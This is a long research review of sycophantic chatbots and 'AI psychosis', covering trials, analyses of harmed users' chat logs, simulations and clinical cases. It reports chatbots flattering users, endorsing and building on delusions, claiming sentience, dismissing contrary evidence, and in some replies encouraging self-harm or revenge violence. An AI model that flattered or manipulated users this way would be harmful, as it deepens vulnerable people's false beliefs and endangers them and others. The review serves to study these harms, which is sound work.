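In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. Across five studies with 3,075 participants, they used versions of GPT-4o that differed in whether they affirmed the user's views.

The finding about effort comes from a study in which 592 people each had one conversation about a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then imagined taking the same problem to a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were larger when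 the other person was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner.

The three-week study assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, many of them about doubtful plans such as ending a friendship. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time.

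The sycophantic chatbot did not measurably reduce the time people spent with others, and its users felt about as well understood by other people as the neutral group did. But they felt better understood by humans than by the chatbot by only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human company became less satisfying because the chatbot made people feel almost as well understood.

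They also tested whether agreement turns users against the other person in a quarrel. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing that person's side, compared with the neutral chatbot. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results. The two teams measured different things, and blaming someone is not the same as refusing to apologise. But the result would also be expected if some of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the critical replies.

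In another study, 500 participants tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### What the trials can say about severe cases

Both teams assigned people to chatbots at random, so the results are good evidence that a chatbot's agreement can change how ordinary adults feel about their relationships. In the three-week study, the effects were no larger among people with weaker social ties. The drift towards a chatbot described at the start of this section has some experimental support, though the average changes were small and nobody measurably withdrew.

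The trials provide much weaker evidence about people like Torres or Madden. Neither team reported that anyone became deluded or left their family, and neither tested a chatbot that called relatives dangerous or unreal. The longest trial had 12 conversations of at most 20 turns each, and the chatbot's history was wiped every time. By contrast, Brooks's single conversation ran to more than a million words in three weeks. Longer use might strengthen the effects, or people might get used to the flattery.

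Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. An average fall of 0.19 points could mean that nearly everyone became slightly less satisfied, or that satisfaction fell by almost four points for one person in twenty and stayed the same for the rest. The trial was too small to detect rare harms. With about 340 people in each group, an outcome that affects one user in a thousand would most likely not have occurred.

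### When distance is good advice

Some people are safer away from their families, and a chatbot that always urged reconciliation would harm them. But the chatbot receives only the user's account. Suppose a woman writes, accurately, that her husband has taken her bank card and locked the computer away at night. He may be controlling her, or he may be trying to save the money that is left after she hardly slept for four days and spent €15,000 on an invention.

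A sensible reply would ask what happened beforehand and whether she feels safe. It could mention a domestic abuse helpline, which she can call without first deciding whether to leave, and suggest talking to a doctor or friend who knows them both. Like the chatbot, a friend hears only her side, but the friend has often met the husband and may notice that she is talking unusually fast.

Advice to leave a relative who hits you is based on something the relative did. ChatGPT reportedly told Madden to ignore family members on the grounds that they were not real, and nothing they did could have disproved that.

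A chatbot's company can also help someone whose family ties broke long ago. The Boston Globe's *She was lonely and depressed. Her ‘beautiful little AI family’ changed everything* profiles Lonnie DiNello, a 48-year-old graduate student in Connecticut who is estranged from much of her family after what she describes as an abusive upbringing. ChatGPT has only her account of the family. Her half-brother agrees that she felt nobody in the family accepted her, but says of their parents, "I truly do think they tried."

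One evening in December 2024, depressed and in bed at six o'clock, she told ChatGPT that nobody seemed to want her anywhere. According to transcripts she shared with the newspaper, it responded kindly and urged her to contact friends. She later created a family of ChatGPT characters, including three boyfriends and a small son. She does not appear to be deluded about them, saying, "Maybe that's just code, but it doesn't make it any less real to me."

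Her social life became busier than it had been in years. An old friend says they talk as much as before, but he worries about her less. When she fell out with another friend, one of the characters told her that she wasn't expecting too much of people, but also that humans are messy and "capable of astonishing tenderness." She got back in touch and they made up. She also stopped taking antidepressants under a psychiatrist's supervision.

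DiNello's improvement can't confidently be credited to ChatGPT, because she was in therapy throughout and had begun training as an art therapist. Her use of it also has drawbacks. She has deleted her dating profile because she prefers an evening with characters who make her feel loved. When she complained to the characters that many people wanted her to give them up, one told her, "You're not wrong for needing this." Her former therapist wrote that she had become calmer and more hopeful, but advised her to use the characters to complement her connections with real people rather than replace them.

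## What happens between user and chatbot as a conversation grows long?

In the long conversations that researchers have read, the chatbot agrees with most of what the user writes, adds claims of its own, and builds on those claims over many messages. The best evidence comes from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. These logs show how a harmful conversation develops, but they can't be used to estimate how often long conversations become harmful.

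### What the logs of 19 users contain

Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from these 19 people, spread over 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. One person's logs contained 31% of the messages. Where the logs recorded the model, it was usually GPT-4o. The team left out logs without signs of delusion, which is why the logs of all 19 people contain delusions.

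The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up a list of 53 behaviours, or "codes", which they then cut to 28. One code, for example, applies when the chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, with the three previous messages as context. For most codes a score of 7 counted as a match, but codes about self-harm and violence required a 9.

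To check the scores, three people judged each of 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answers. Gemini's answers agreed with the majority's 78% of the time. Gemini missed only 8 of the 191 matches that people found, but people rejected 116 of the 299 that it reported.

| Behaviour | Share of that speaker's messages | Gemini's matches that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
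| Chatbot brings in mystical or metaphysical themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

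The percentages are averages across the 19 people, so the heaviest user does not dominate them. The last column shows that some percentages are much more reliable than others. If people would confirm only 4 in 13 matches for grand significance throughout the logs, the true rate would be about 12% instead of 37.5%. Thirteen messages are too few to correct the figure confidently, and the human judges often disagreed about this code. The 21.2% for claims of sentience is more reliable.

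Moore and colleagues studied 19 people's conversations with chatbots and found at least one of six sycophantic behaviours in more than 70% of the chatbot messages. That total includes restating what the user has said, which a good listener also does. The study had no comparison group of ordinary long conversations, so it isn't clear how much of the praise GPT-4o would have given to any user.

The researchers describe a common pattern in which the chatbot rephrases a user's idea, extends it, and then tells the user it is important. When one user suggested in passing that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy."

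Open dismissal of contrary evidence was much rarer, at 2.7% of chatbot messages, but it could still matter a great deal. One user brought the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that argued against the user's belief in AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

### Affection, crises and the length of conversations

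Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and all of them expressed friendship. When a user wrote something romantic, the odds that the chatbot would express romantic interest within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the baseline. But romantic messages come in clusters, so some of this increase arises because the user and chatbot were already in a romantic exchange.

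Moore and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of message occur in longer conversations. For each code they fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

and used β₁ to compare messages with and without the code at the same relative point. Romantic messages, from either side, had more than twice as many messages after them. For chatbot claims of sentience, the remainder was over 50% longer. If an ordinary message halfway through had 40 messages still to come, a romantic one at the same point would have more than 80.

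Declarations of love may keep people talking, but a long conversation also gives affection more time to develop, and people who are fond of a chatbot probably talk to it longer anyway. Because the equation compares different people and conversations, it can't show how long the same conversation would have lasted if the chatbot had turned the user down.

The team also examined the chatbot's replies to 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%.

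These last figures are less certain than they look. Two researchers read all of the users' crisis messages, but Gemini classified the replies, and when people checked ten replies it had labeled as facilitating violence, they confirmed only three. Most of the messages also came from very few people, since only two users sent more than four violent ones. But some of the replies were plainly dangerous. One user, who believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, threatened to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

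### Why training on human preferences produces agreement

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements. In the common version, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its replies higher.

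People often prefer replies that agree with them, and they talk more to chatbots that do. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), this is enough for training on user feedback or engagement to produce sycophancy, even if no one at the company wants a flattering product.

Training can also turn people's slight preference for agreement into a chatbot's strong tendency to agree. Suppose people choose an agreeing reply over an equally good disagreeing one 55% of the time. A standard reward model would score the agreeing reply higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training pushes the chatbot towards the higher score, while a penalty discourages it from moving too far from the original model. The textbook solution multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(score gap ÷ penalty strength). With an assumed penalty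 strength of 0.05, that factor is about 55, so a chatbot that had agreed half the time would agree 98% of the time.

Actual training stops well short of this solution, and developers also reward accuracy. Chandra and colleagues cite, as a rough estimate, an earlier measurement that put the rate of sycophantic replies at 50% to 70% across several leading models. Still, the example shows why a small bias in the ratings can matter and why a company might not notice it by reading a few ratings.

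The ratings are also made too early to reflect later harm. Someone who compares two replies looks at them for a minute or so and cannot know that the user will quit a job three weeks later. OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for its flattering GPT-4o update.

### How earlier replies shape later ones

A chatbot would tend to continue a conversation the way it started even if it had no preference for agreement. A language model produces likely continuations of the text in its context, and because most writing is consistent, a likely continuation usually matches what came before. After forty messages in which the chatbot has presented itself as a newly conscious being called Solara, it will most likely write the next message as Solara too.

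The same applies to facts. Suppose that in message 40 a chatbot makes up a successful test of a user's battery design, and in message 200 the user asks it to draft a letter to investors. The invented test is now part of the context, with nothing to distinguish it from a real one. A letter that mentions the successful test fits the conversation better than one that admits there was none. The user may read the letter as further confirmation, although it rests entirely on the earlier invention.

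Users sometimes carry this material into new chats themselves. One of the 19 asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The user pasted the message into many conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot told them the message had caused "emergent behavior". Each of those chats began with a description of the persona, so the persona's return was not evidence of a lasting being. A memory feature can have much the same effect without any pasting.

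Gemini encouraged Allan Brooks's theory when reporters had it continue part of his ChatGPT conversation, but doubted the theory when Brooks asked it a neutral question without that history. The context may also help explain this difference.

### Who keeps a delusion going?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's logs to estimate how user and chatbot influence each other. They labeled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. About 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages endorsed one. They then tested how well the earlier labels predicted the next one.

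Their model has four paths of influence. A user's delusional messages can affect the chatbot's later messages and the user's own, and the chatbot's can do the same. Along each path, the influence of a delusional message after n turns is

β × e^(−λn)

where β sets the strength and λ sets how fast it fades. A turn here is one message from whichever speaker is being influenced. The model adds up the influence of all earlier delusional messages to get the log-odds that the next message will endorse a delusion. An increase of 0.69 in log-odds doubles the odds.

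| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's message has a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. After five turns, less than a thousandth of that effect remains, while a chatbot message keeps about a quarter of its influence on the chatbot's own later replies. If a user makes one strange claim and then asks ordinary questions for a while, the claim soon stops having a direct effect in this model, but the chatbot's replies endorsing it can keep the subject going.

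Slow fading also lets influence build up. If one speaker endorsed the delusion in every message, the total influence would level off at 1 ÷ (1 − e^(−λ)) times that of the latest message alone. This multiplier is about 1.3 for the user's influence on the chatbot and about 4.2 for the chatbot's influence on itself. This is why the chatbot's effect on itself has by far the highest average in the table, even though its β is much lower than the β for the user's effect on the chatbot. On average, the chatbot's effect on itself roughly triples the odds of another delusional reply, and for about a quarter of chatbot messages it multiplies them by more than seven.

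Mehta and colleagues point out that public debate has focused on sycophancy, which concerns how the chatbot responds to the user. If their estimates are right, a chatbot that flattered people less might still sustain a delusion it had endorsed earlier. Developers have good reasons to want chatbots to be consistent, since a tutor that contradicts its last answer is not much use. The researchers therefore suggest testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has written something harmful.

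The team tested whether chatbots influence users by removing the chatbot-to-user path from the model and refitting it. The reduced model predicted the messages much worse (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001), so the chatbot's messages help predict what users write next, even after accounting for the users' own earlier messages.

The researchers acknowledge that prediction does not prove influence. A user who is sleeping less each night might become more deluded whatever the chatbot writes, and the chatbot's replies could track that change without causing it. The labels also leave out a lot. A user who writes "go on" endorses nothing but keeps the delusional story going, so some of the influence attributed to the chatbot in the model may come from the user.

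The labelling method may exaggerate how long influence lasts. The language model that labelled each message also saw the three before it, so a delusional passage could have made it more likely to wrongly label the next message as delusional. Mehta and colleagues treat every label as correct, although people disagreed with about a quarter of the delusion labels on chatbot messages and a third of those on user messages. The large difference between the chatbot's influence on itself and the other paths of influence is more convincing than the exact half-lives.

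### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

The logs can't show what a user believed after each reply, but a small calculation can show how belief might grow. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his invention works. He asks a chatbot about it six times, and each time it supports him. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, tells him to calculate

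new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the invention works ÷ chance of this reply if it doesn't)

A user who gives his invention a 10% chance of working puts the odds at 1 to 9. If he thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to reply supportively when an invention works as when it doesn't, each supportive reply doubles his odds. After six such replies, the odds are 64 to 9, or a chance of about 88%.

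| Supportive replies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His belief, counting each reply as 2-to-1 evidence | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% | 78% | 88% |
| Justified belief if the chatbot always agrees | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

His arithmetic is correct, but he overestimates how much evidence the replies provide. A chatbot that always agrees is as likely to support an invention that fails as one that works, so the ratio is 1 and his belief should stay at 10%. If the chatbot supported every invention that works and four out of five of those that fail, the ratio would be 1.25, and six independent supportive replies would justify a belief of about 30%. In practice the replies would not be independent, because later ones would be partly based on earlier ones.

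Chandra and colleagues built a simulation around the same mistake. A user talks to a bot about a claim that is either true or false, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the more strongly they believe it, the more often they state it. The bot then draws two relevant facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells the user about one of them. An impartial reply reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whatever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it is false. The proportion of sycophantic replies is π.

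The user then revises their belief in the claim, H, by

p_new(H) ∝ p_old(H) × p(D | H) × p′(reply | D)

Chandra and colleagues model a user who interprets each reply according to how they think the bot chose it. The user can't see which facts the bot has, so they add up the probabilities for all the facts it might have had. A naive user thinks the bot is always impartial, and so treats every reply as 3-to-2 evidence. Starting from 50%, they need 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones to become 99% sure of the falsehood, which the researchers call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

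The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of π, the share of replies that were sycophantic. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial bot but significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became sure of the falsehood and the other half became sure of the truth, though with no better reason. The sycophantic bot supports whatever opinion the user last stated, so a user who happens to drift one way states that view more often and gets more support for it.

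A bot that made random false claims caused fewer spirals than one that fitted its false claims to the user's opinion, which suggests that sycophancy has an effect beyond that of ordinary error. Random errors can support or contradict what the user already believes, while sycophantic ones keep reinforcing it.

#### When the bot never lies

Restricting the bot to true facts reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because a truthful bot can still choose which fact to mention. If a user doubts that vaccines are safe, it can report one child's severe allergic reaction and leave out a large study that found no link with autism. When the bot has two true facts to choose from, and each has a 40% chance of being misleading, at least one is misleading in 64% of rounds. An impartial bot would pass on a misleading fact in only 40% of rounds.

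The common advice to ask a chatbot for sources can help users spot an invented study, but a list of real sources may still be one-sided.

#### When the user knows about the flattery

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how the bot flatters but not how often. This user estimates the rate of flattery, π, while judging whether the claim is true. If the bot agrees with everything, the user soon notices and discounts what it reports. Spirals became much rarer, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. A moderately flattering bot is harder to dismiss because some of its replies are informative.

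A chatbot that flattered the informed user with true facts was even more effective than one that lied. The researchers think this is because a biased selection of true facts is harder to detect than fabrications.

However, the danger to the informed user is small in absolute terms. By a general result in probability theory, someone who starts at 50% and reasons correctly from correct assumptions will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about once in 99 tries. The informed user's assumptions about the bot are correct, so their rate of catastrophic spirals, averaged over all levels of flattery, can't be much more than 1%. The naive user lacks this protection because they reason correctly from the false assumption that the bot is impartial. The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title makes the result sound more surprising than it is. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small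 increase in risk could affect many people when a billion use chatbots.

Real users who notice flattery do not always discount it. Eugene Torres and Brooks both came to suspect it but continued their conversations. In earlier research that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people became more sceptical once they noticed it, but one described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way." Unlike real users, the simulated user has no friends, newspapers or calculator to consult, and cannot get tired or fall in love. The simulation therefore shows that flattery can produce false certainty without any fault in the user's reasoning, but not how much of the certainty in real cases arose that way.

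### Tests that change the conversation history

Researchers can directly test how a long history affects a chatbot by giving it more or less of the same conversation and comparing what it writes next. Nicholls and colleagues (2026) did this with five models in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*. They wrote messages for a simulated user called Lee, who had depression and had withdrawn from other people (Futurism, *Hammer of Witches*). Lee gradually came to believe that the world is a computer simulation.

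Lee sent the models worrying messages at three points, which 404 Media lists as the start of the conversation, after 50 turns, and after all 116. Human raters then judged how risky and how safe the replies were. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini did worst, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. A later paper, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), credits the study with showing that models differ in how they respond to accumulated context, but objects that it used a loosely controlled script and did not make AI itself part of the delusion. The later paper's own test followed 15 models through 30 days of worsening delusion and found four different patterns of response, so a long history evidently doesn't affect every model in the same way.

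*DelusionEval* (Moore, 2026) used real chat logs and found that models failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases with 350 extra earlier messages in the context, compared with 30.0% without them.

These tests measure what the chatbot writes but not what happens to the user. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both by having a language model play the user. They selected 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal, and matched them with a comparison group who posted about subjects like cooking and engineering. GPT-5-nano imitated each person based on five of their posts and talked to GPT-5, a Llama model or a Qwen model for 34 turns.

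The team trained a classifier to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely each message resembled posts from the first set of forums. With all three chatbots, this score rose over the conversation for the simulated users based on those forums and stayed level or fell for the others. It rose fastest in conversations about whether reality is fake, where the chatbots wrote things like "it can be difficult to fully prove what is real." That statement is philosophically defensible, but a frightened person could take it as confirmation that reality is fake.

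In a second version, the researchers gave the chatbots the user's current score before each reply. The chatbots became more cautious, and the scores now fell as the conversations went on. Both versions used the same kind of simulated user, so this is fairly good evidence that the chatbots' replies affected how these conversations went.

It is much weaker evidence about people. Language models tend to continue in the direction of the preceding text, so a simulated user may calm down or become more deluded far more readily than a person would. Shimgekar and colleagues warn that two models talking to each other may reinforce a pattern by themselves. The score may also partly measure the topic, since someone who feels distressingly detached from their own body can write a great deal about unreality without being deluded.

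The interface researchers use may matter too. Testers mostly use the developer interface and almost never the apps or websites where the public talks to chatbots. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns.

### The feedback-loop account

Before most of these measurements existed, Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues proposed that user and chatbot form a loop, which they called a "technological *folie à deux*". As Mehta and colleagues summarise it, the user brings up a false belief, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more convinced, so the next round starts with a stronger and more elaborate belief. Dohnány's team stressed that the risk depends on both sides, since a chatbot that agrees with and adapts to its user is more dangerous for someone who is isolated or has trouble testing their ideas against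 reality.

A chatbot computes its replies from what the user has written, so the first half of the loop is easy to establish. The second half, in which the replies strengthen the user's belief, is harder to establish. Mehta and colleagues' results are consistent with it, and the simulation by Shimgekar and colleagues shows it in artificial users. No ethics committee would allow the direct test, which would be to give people who are becoming deluded either an agreeable or a sceptical chatbot and see who gets worse. These studies also do not establish whether the loop can make a healthy person ill.

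In Mehta and colleagues' model, influence builds up in this kind of loop only if new delusional messages arrive before the effect of the old ones has faded. Otherwise, the conversation tends to settle down, which may be one reason most people can discuss a strange idea with a chatbot and then move on.

The model represents time in turns, however, not hours. This is reasonable for the chatbot, because its context may contain the same text when someone returns to an old chat after a week. The person may change much more in that week, since they might sleep, see friends or show the idea to someone who understands it. Psychiatrists traditionally treated *folie à deux* by separating the two people, but when a user takes a break and then reopens the same chat, only the user has changed.

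## Does the chatbot cause the harm, or was an illness already under way?

There is reasonable evidence that chatbots can make an existing illness worse, but much weaker evidence that they can make someone psychotic who would otherwise have stayed well. A transcript in which a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs looks much the same whether the chatbot made a healthy person ill or the illness had already begun.

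### Four possibilities

Karthik Sarma, the UCSF psychiatrist, described three possible explanations to López González. Heavy chatbot use might be a symptom of psychosis, it might set off psychosis in someone who was never predisposed to it, or it might make people who "were always going to get sick" become ill sooner or more severely.

| Possibility | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The chatbot starts an illness | More people become psychotic, and those who give up chatbots mostly stay well |
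| The chatbot brings an illness on earlier | First episodes come at younger ages, but no more people fall ill over a lifetime |
| The chatbot worsens an illness | Heavy users have longer or more severe episodes, and improve when they stop |
| The chatbot only supplies the theme, and heavy use is a symptom | The same people fall ill at the same time, and taking the chatbot away changes little |

Flathers, Roux and Torous proposed catalyst, amplifier and object roles that roughly match the first, third and fourth rows, but their typology has no role for an illness that comes early. Their co-author role describes what the chatbot encourages, whatever the person's history. Torous's example of this role in the Harvard Gazette is a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his plan.

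In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) applied the typology to the 28 Vanderbilt patients with "AI psychosis". They classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six and a catalyst in three, while one case fitted no role. They never classed it as a co-author, perhaps because doctors' notes rarely describe how a conversation developed. The raters agreed on 83% of their classifications, but nobody has validated the categories clinically.

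Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, and in at least 14 of those cases the raters did not think the chatbot had started the illness. Sixteen of the 28 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. At least five patients were therefore in their first psychotic episode but had been admitted before, presumably for something else.

First episodes were much less common in the comparison groups, at 18% among patients with a psychotic disorder who used chatbots for ordinary purposes and 29% among those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. Doctors may also ask new patients more questions, and so be more likely to hear about a chatbot.

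### Why a list of cases can't settle it

Many people would become psychotic while using chatbots even if chatbots had no effect on them. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 people a year. In early 2026 about 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, a figure Morrin and colleagues cite in their study of the 185 reports. At the average rate, the number of first episodes among them each year would be

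900,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 240,000

or about 4,600 a week. The uncertainty in the average alone gives a range of roughly 198,000 to 285,000. The true number could lie outside that range, because rates differed greatly between places and 79% of the studies Jongsma and colleagues found were European, while ChatGPT has users all over the world.

By early 2026 the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, according to Chandra and colleagues. If one ChatGPT user in a hundred talks to it heavily, about 2,400 of these heavy users would have a first episode of psychosis each year even if the chatbot played no part. That is about eight times the number of cases the project had documented. Some of these users would have delusions about the chatbot because they spend their days talking to it.

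By the same arithmetic, a real effect could go unnoticed. If heavy use doubled the risk for that one user in a hundred, it would cause 2,400 extra episodes a year but raise the total by only 1%, which hospital statistics would probably not show. Torous, a psychiatrist, has seen no wave of new patients, but chatbots could still be making thousands of people ill.

Base rates also do not count people who never receive a diagnosis. Allan Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic, so he would not be among the 240,000.

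### Cases without an earlier illness

The UCSF patient, the Danish student and the London man had never been psychotic or manic before. That is weaker evidence against an existing illness than it seems, because everyone who develops schizophrenia or bipolar disorder has no such history until the first episode.

Aquilina's case of a 13-year-old girl shows how later events can change the explanation. Her chat log began three months before she reached hospital, and her doctors found no underlying physical disease, although she probably had a viral infection. Treatment ended her mania within three weeks. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She had relatives with mood disorders, had been anxious and depressed before, and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. She might well have become ill eventually without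 the chatbot. The chatbot could still have brought the illness on sooner, but nobody can say when it would otherwise have started.

Morrin and colleagues, who reviewed AI-associated delusions in *Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026, consider it unclear whether chatbots can cause psychosis in someone with no prior vulnerability. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan summarise the cases from that review and related papers in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026). Chatbots validated and elaborated users' false beliefs, and in some cases suggested them. Some users had no recorded history of severe mental illness, but a person can have an inherited vulnerability that no doctor has had reason to record.

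Age might help show whether the chatbot caused the harm or an illness was already under way. Pollak and colleagues note emerging evidence that many reported cases involve people older than usual for a first psychosis. Brooks was 47 and Micky Small 53, well past the years when schizophrenia most often begins. This would make sense if chatbots were making people ill who would otherwise have stayed well. But delusional disorder often begins in middle age, and people who approach reporters or a support group may be older than those who don't. The Vanderbilt patients, who came from hospital records, had a median age of 27.5.

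### Sleep loss and other risk factors

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* lists earlier psychotic or mood disorders, stimulant drugs, social isolation and disturbed sleep among the circumstances of documented cases. The UCSF patient was grieving for her brother and, according to López González, was prone to magical thinking. The London man had lost a parent a few years earlier and had gambling debts, according to Shah and Morrin. Brooks was smoking more cannabis, which raises the risk of psychosis, especially with heavy use. Any of these could account for part of what happened, but most are also common among people who stay well, so none is enough to explain it alone.

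Sleep is the hardest to interpret. Someone who is becoming manic may be awake at four in the morning and talk to a chatbot because nobody else is up. But a chatbot can also keep a healthy person awake, and lost sleep can set off mania. The 13-year-old recalled, "I would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it." Her lost sleep may have been part of how the chatbot harmed her. A study that statistically adjusted for sleep would correct an error if emerging mania was keeping people awake, but it would hide a real effect if the chatbot was.

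Torous also says that when AI does seem to have been the catalyst, people have often overused it, stayed up all night and isolated themselves, and that any of these could push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. If that is what happened, the hours spent with the chatbot may have mattered more than anything it wrote.

Cause and effect can also run both ways in the same person. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a clinical review, considers it equally plausible that a psychiatric vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then worsens the underlying condition. For example, an anxious man might turn to a chatbot because he already suspects his neighbours, and the conversation might give him more convincing reasons to suspect them.

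### Relapse and transcripts

When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a side effect, they check whether the effect disappears after the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient restarts it. The UCSF patient's delusions did return after she resumed long conversations, but her medication and sleep had also changed, so the conversations may not have caused the relapse. The Danish student recovered even though he kept using ChatGPT in hospital.

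Transcripts can show who first mentioned a belief. If the chatbot did, it is harder to argue that it merely repeated the user's delusion. The chatbot may have been the first to mention Small's past lives, but the only evidence is her memory. The London man raised most of the grand ideas himself. He asked whether he had "completed life", and ChatGPT answered that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment".

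Shah and Morrin found no sign in his transcript that he had asked ChatGPT to be so supportive, though he might have done so in a chat they didn't have. ChatGPT also gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. He later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or other health professional. He had recovered by then, so the comparison can't show whether that reply would have helped him when he was ill.

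Even when a chatbot's reply is clearly harmful, a better one might not have changed the outcome. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, so the user might have become just as deluded with a sceptical chatbot. Their analysis can't rule this out, because it shows only that a chatbot's messages help predict the user's next ones.

Mehta and colleagues propose that chatbots may turn a harmless odd belief into a clinical delusion by making the person think about it more and hold it more firmly. Many healthy people have unusual beliefs, and patients differ from them largely in how preoccupied, convinced and distressed they are. A chatbot could plausibly worsen an illness this way, but the team had no direct measure of conviction or distress.

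Interference with treatment is easier to trace, as when the London man cited ChatGPT's advice when he refused his antipsychotic. A chatbot can harm a patient this way even if it played no part in causing the illness.

### The cluster of cases in mid-2025

Of the 185 reports, 86 include the month the harm began, and in most of those it began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released the overly flattering version of GPT-4o and expanded ChatGPT's memory in April. They add that the cluster may simply reflect growing use of chatbots.

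Press attention and the timing of the survey could also have produced a cluster. The form opened on 7 August 2025, soon after the first widely read articles, and people who recognised themselves in those articles would often have had a recent episode to report. Someone whose trouble began that December had much less time to recover, hear of the group and respond before the survey closed in early February. The dates could therefore cluster around the middle of 2025 even if the same number of people had come to harm every month.

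The Vanderbilt records did not depend on anyone answering a survey. Doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But more than half of the search period came after that release, so about 16 cases would have fallen in it if they had been spread evenly. More people were using chatbots by then, and more doctors had heard of "AI psychosis".

Exact dates would allow a better test of whether the April update caused harm. If it did, harms should have increased within days of 25 April and fallen after OpenAI withdrew the update, whereas an effect of the memory feature would have continued.

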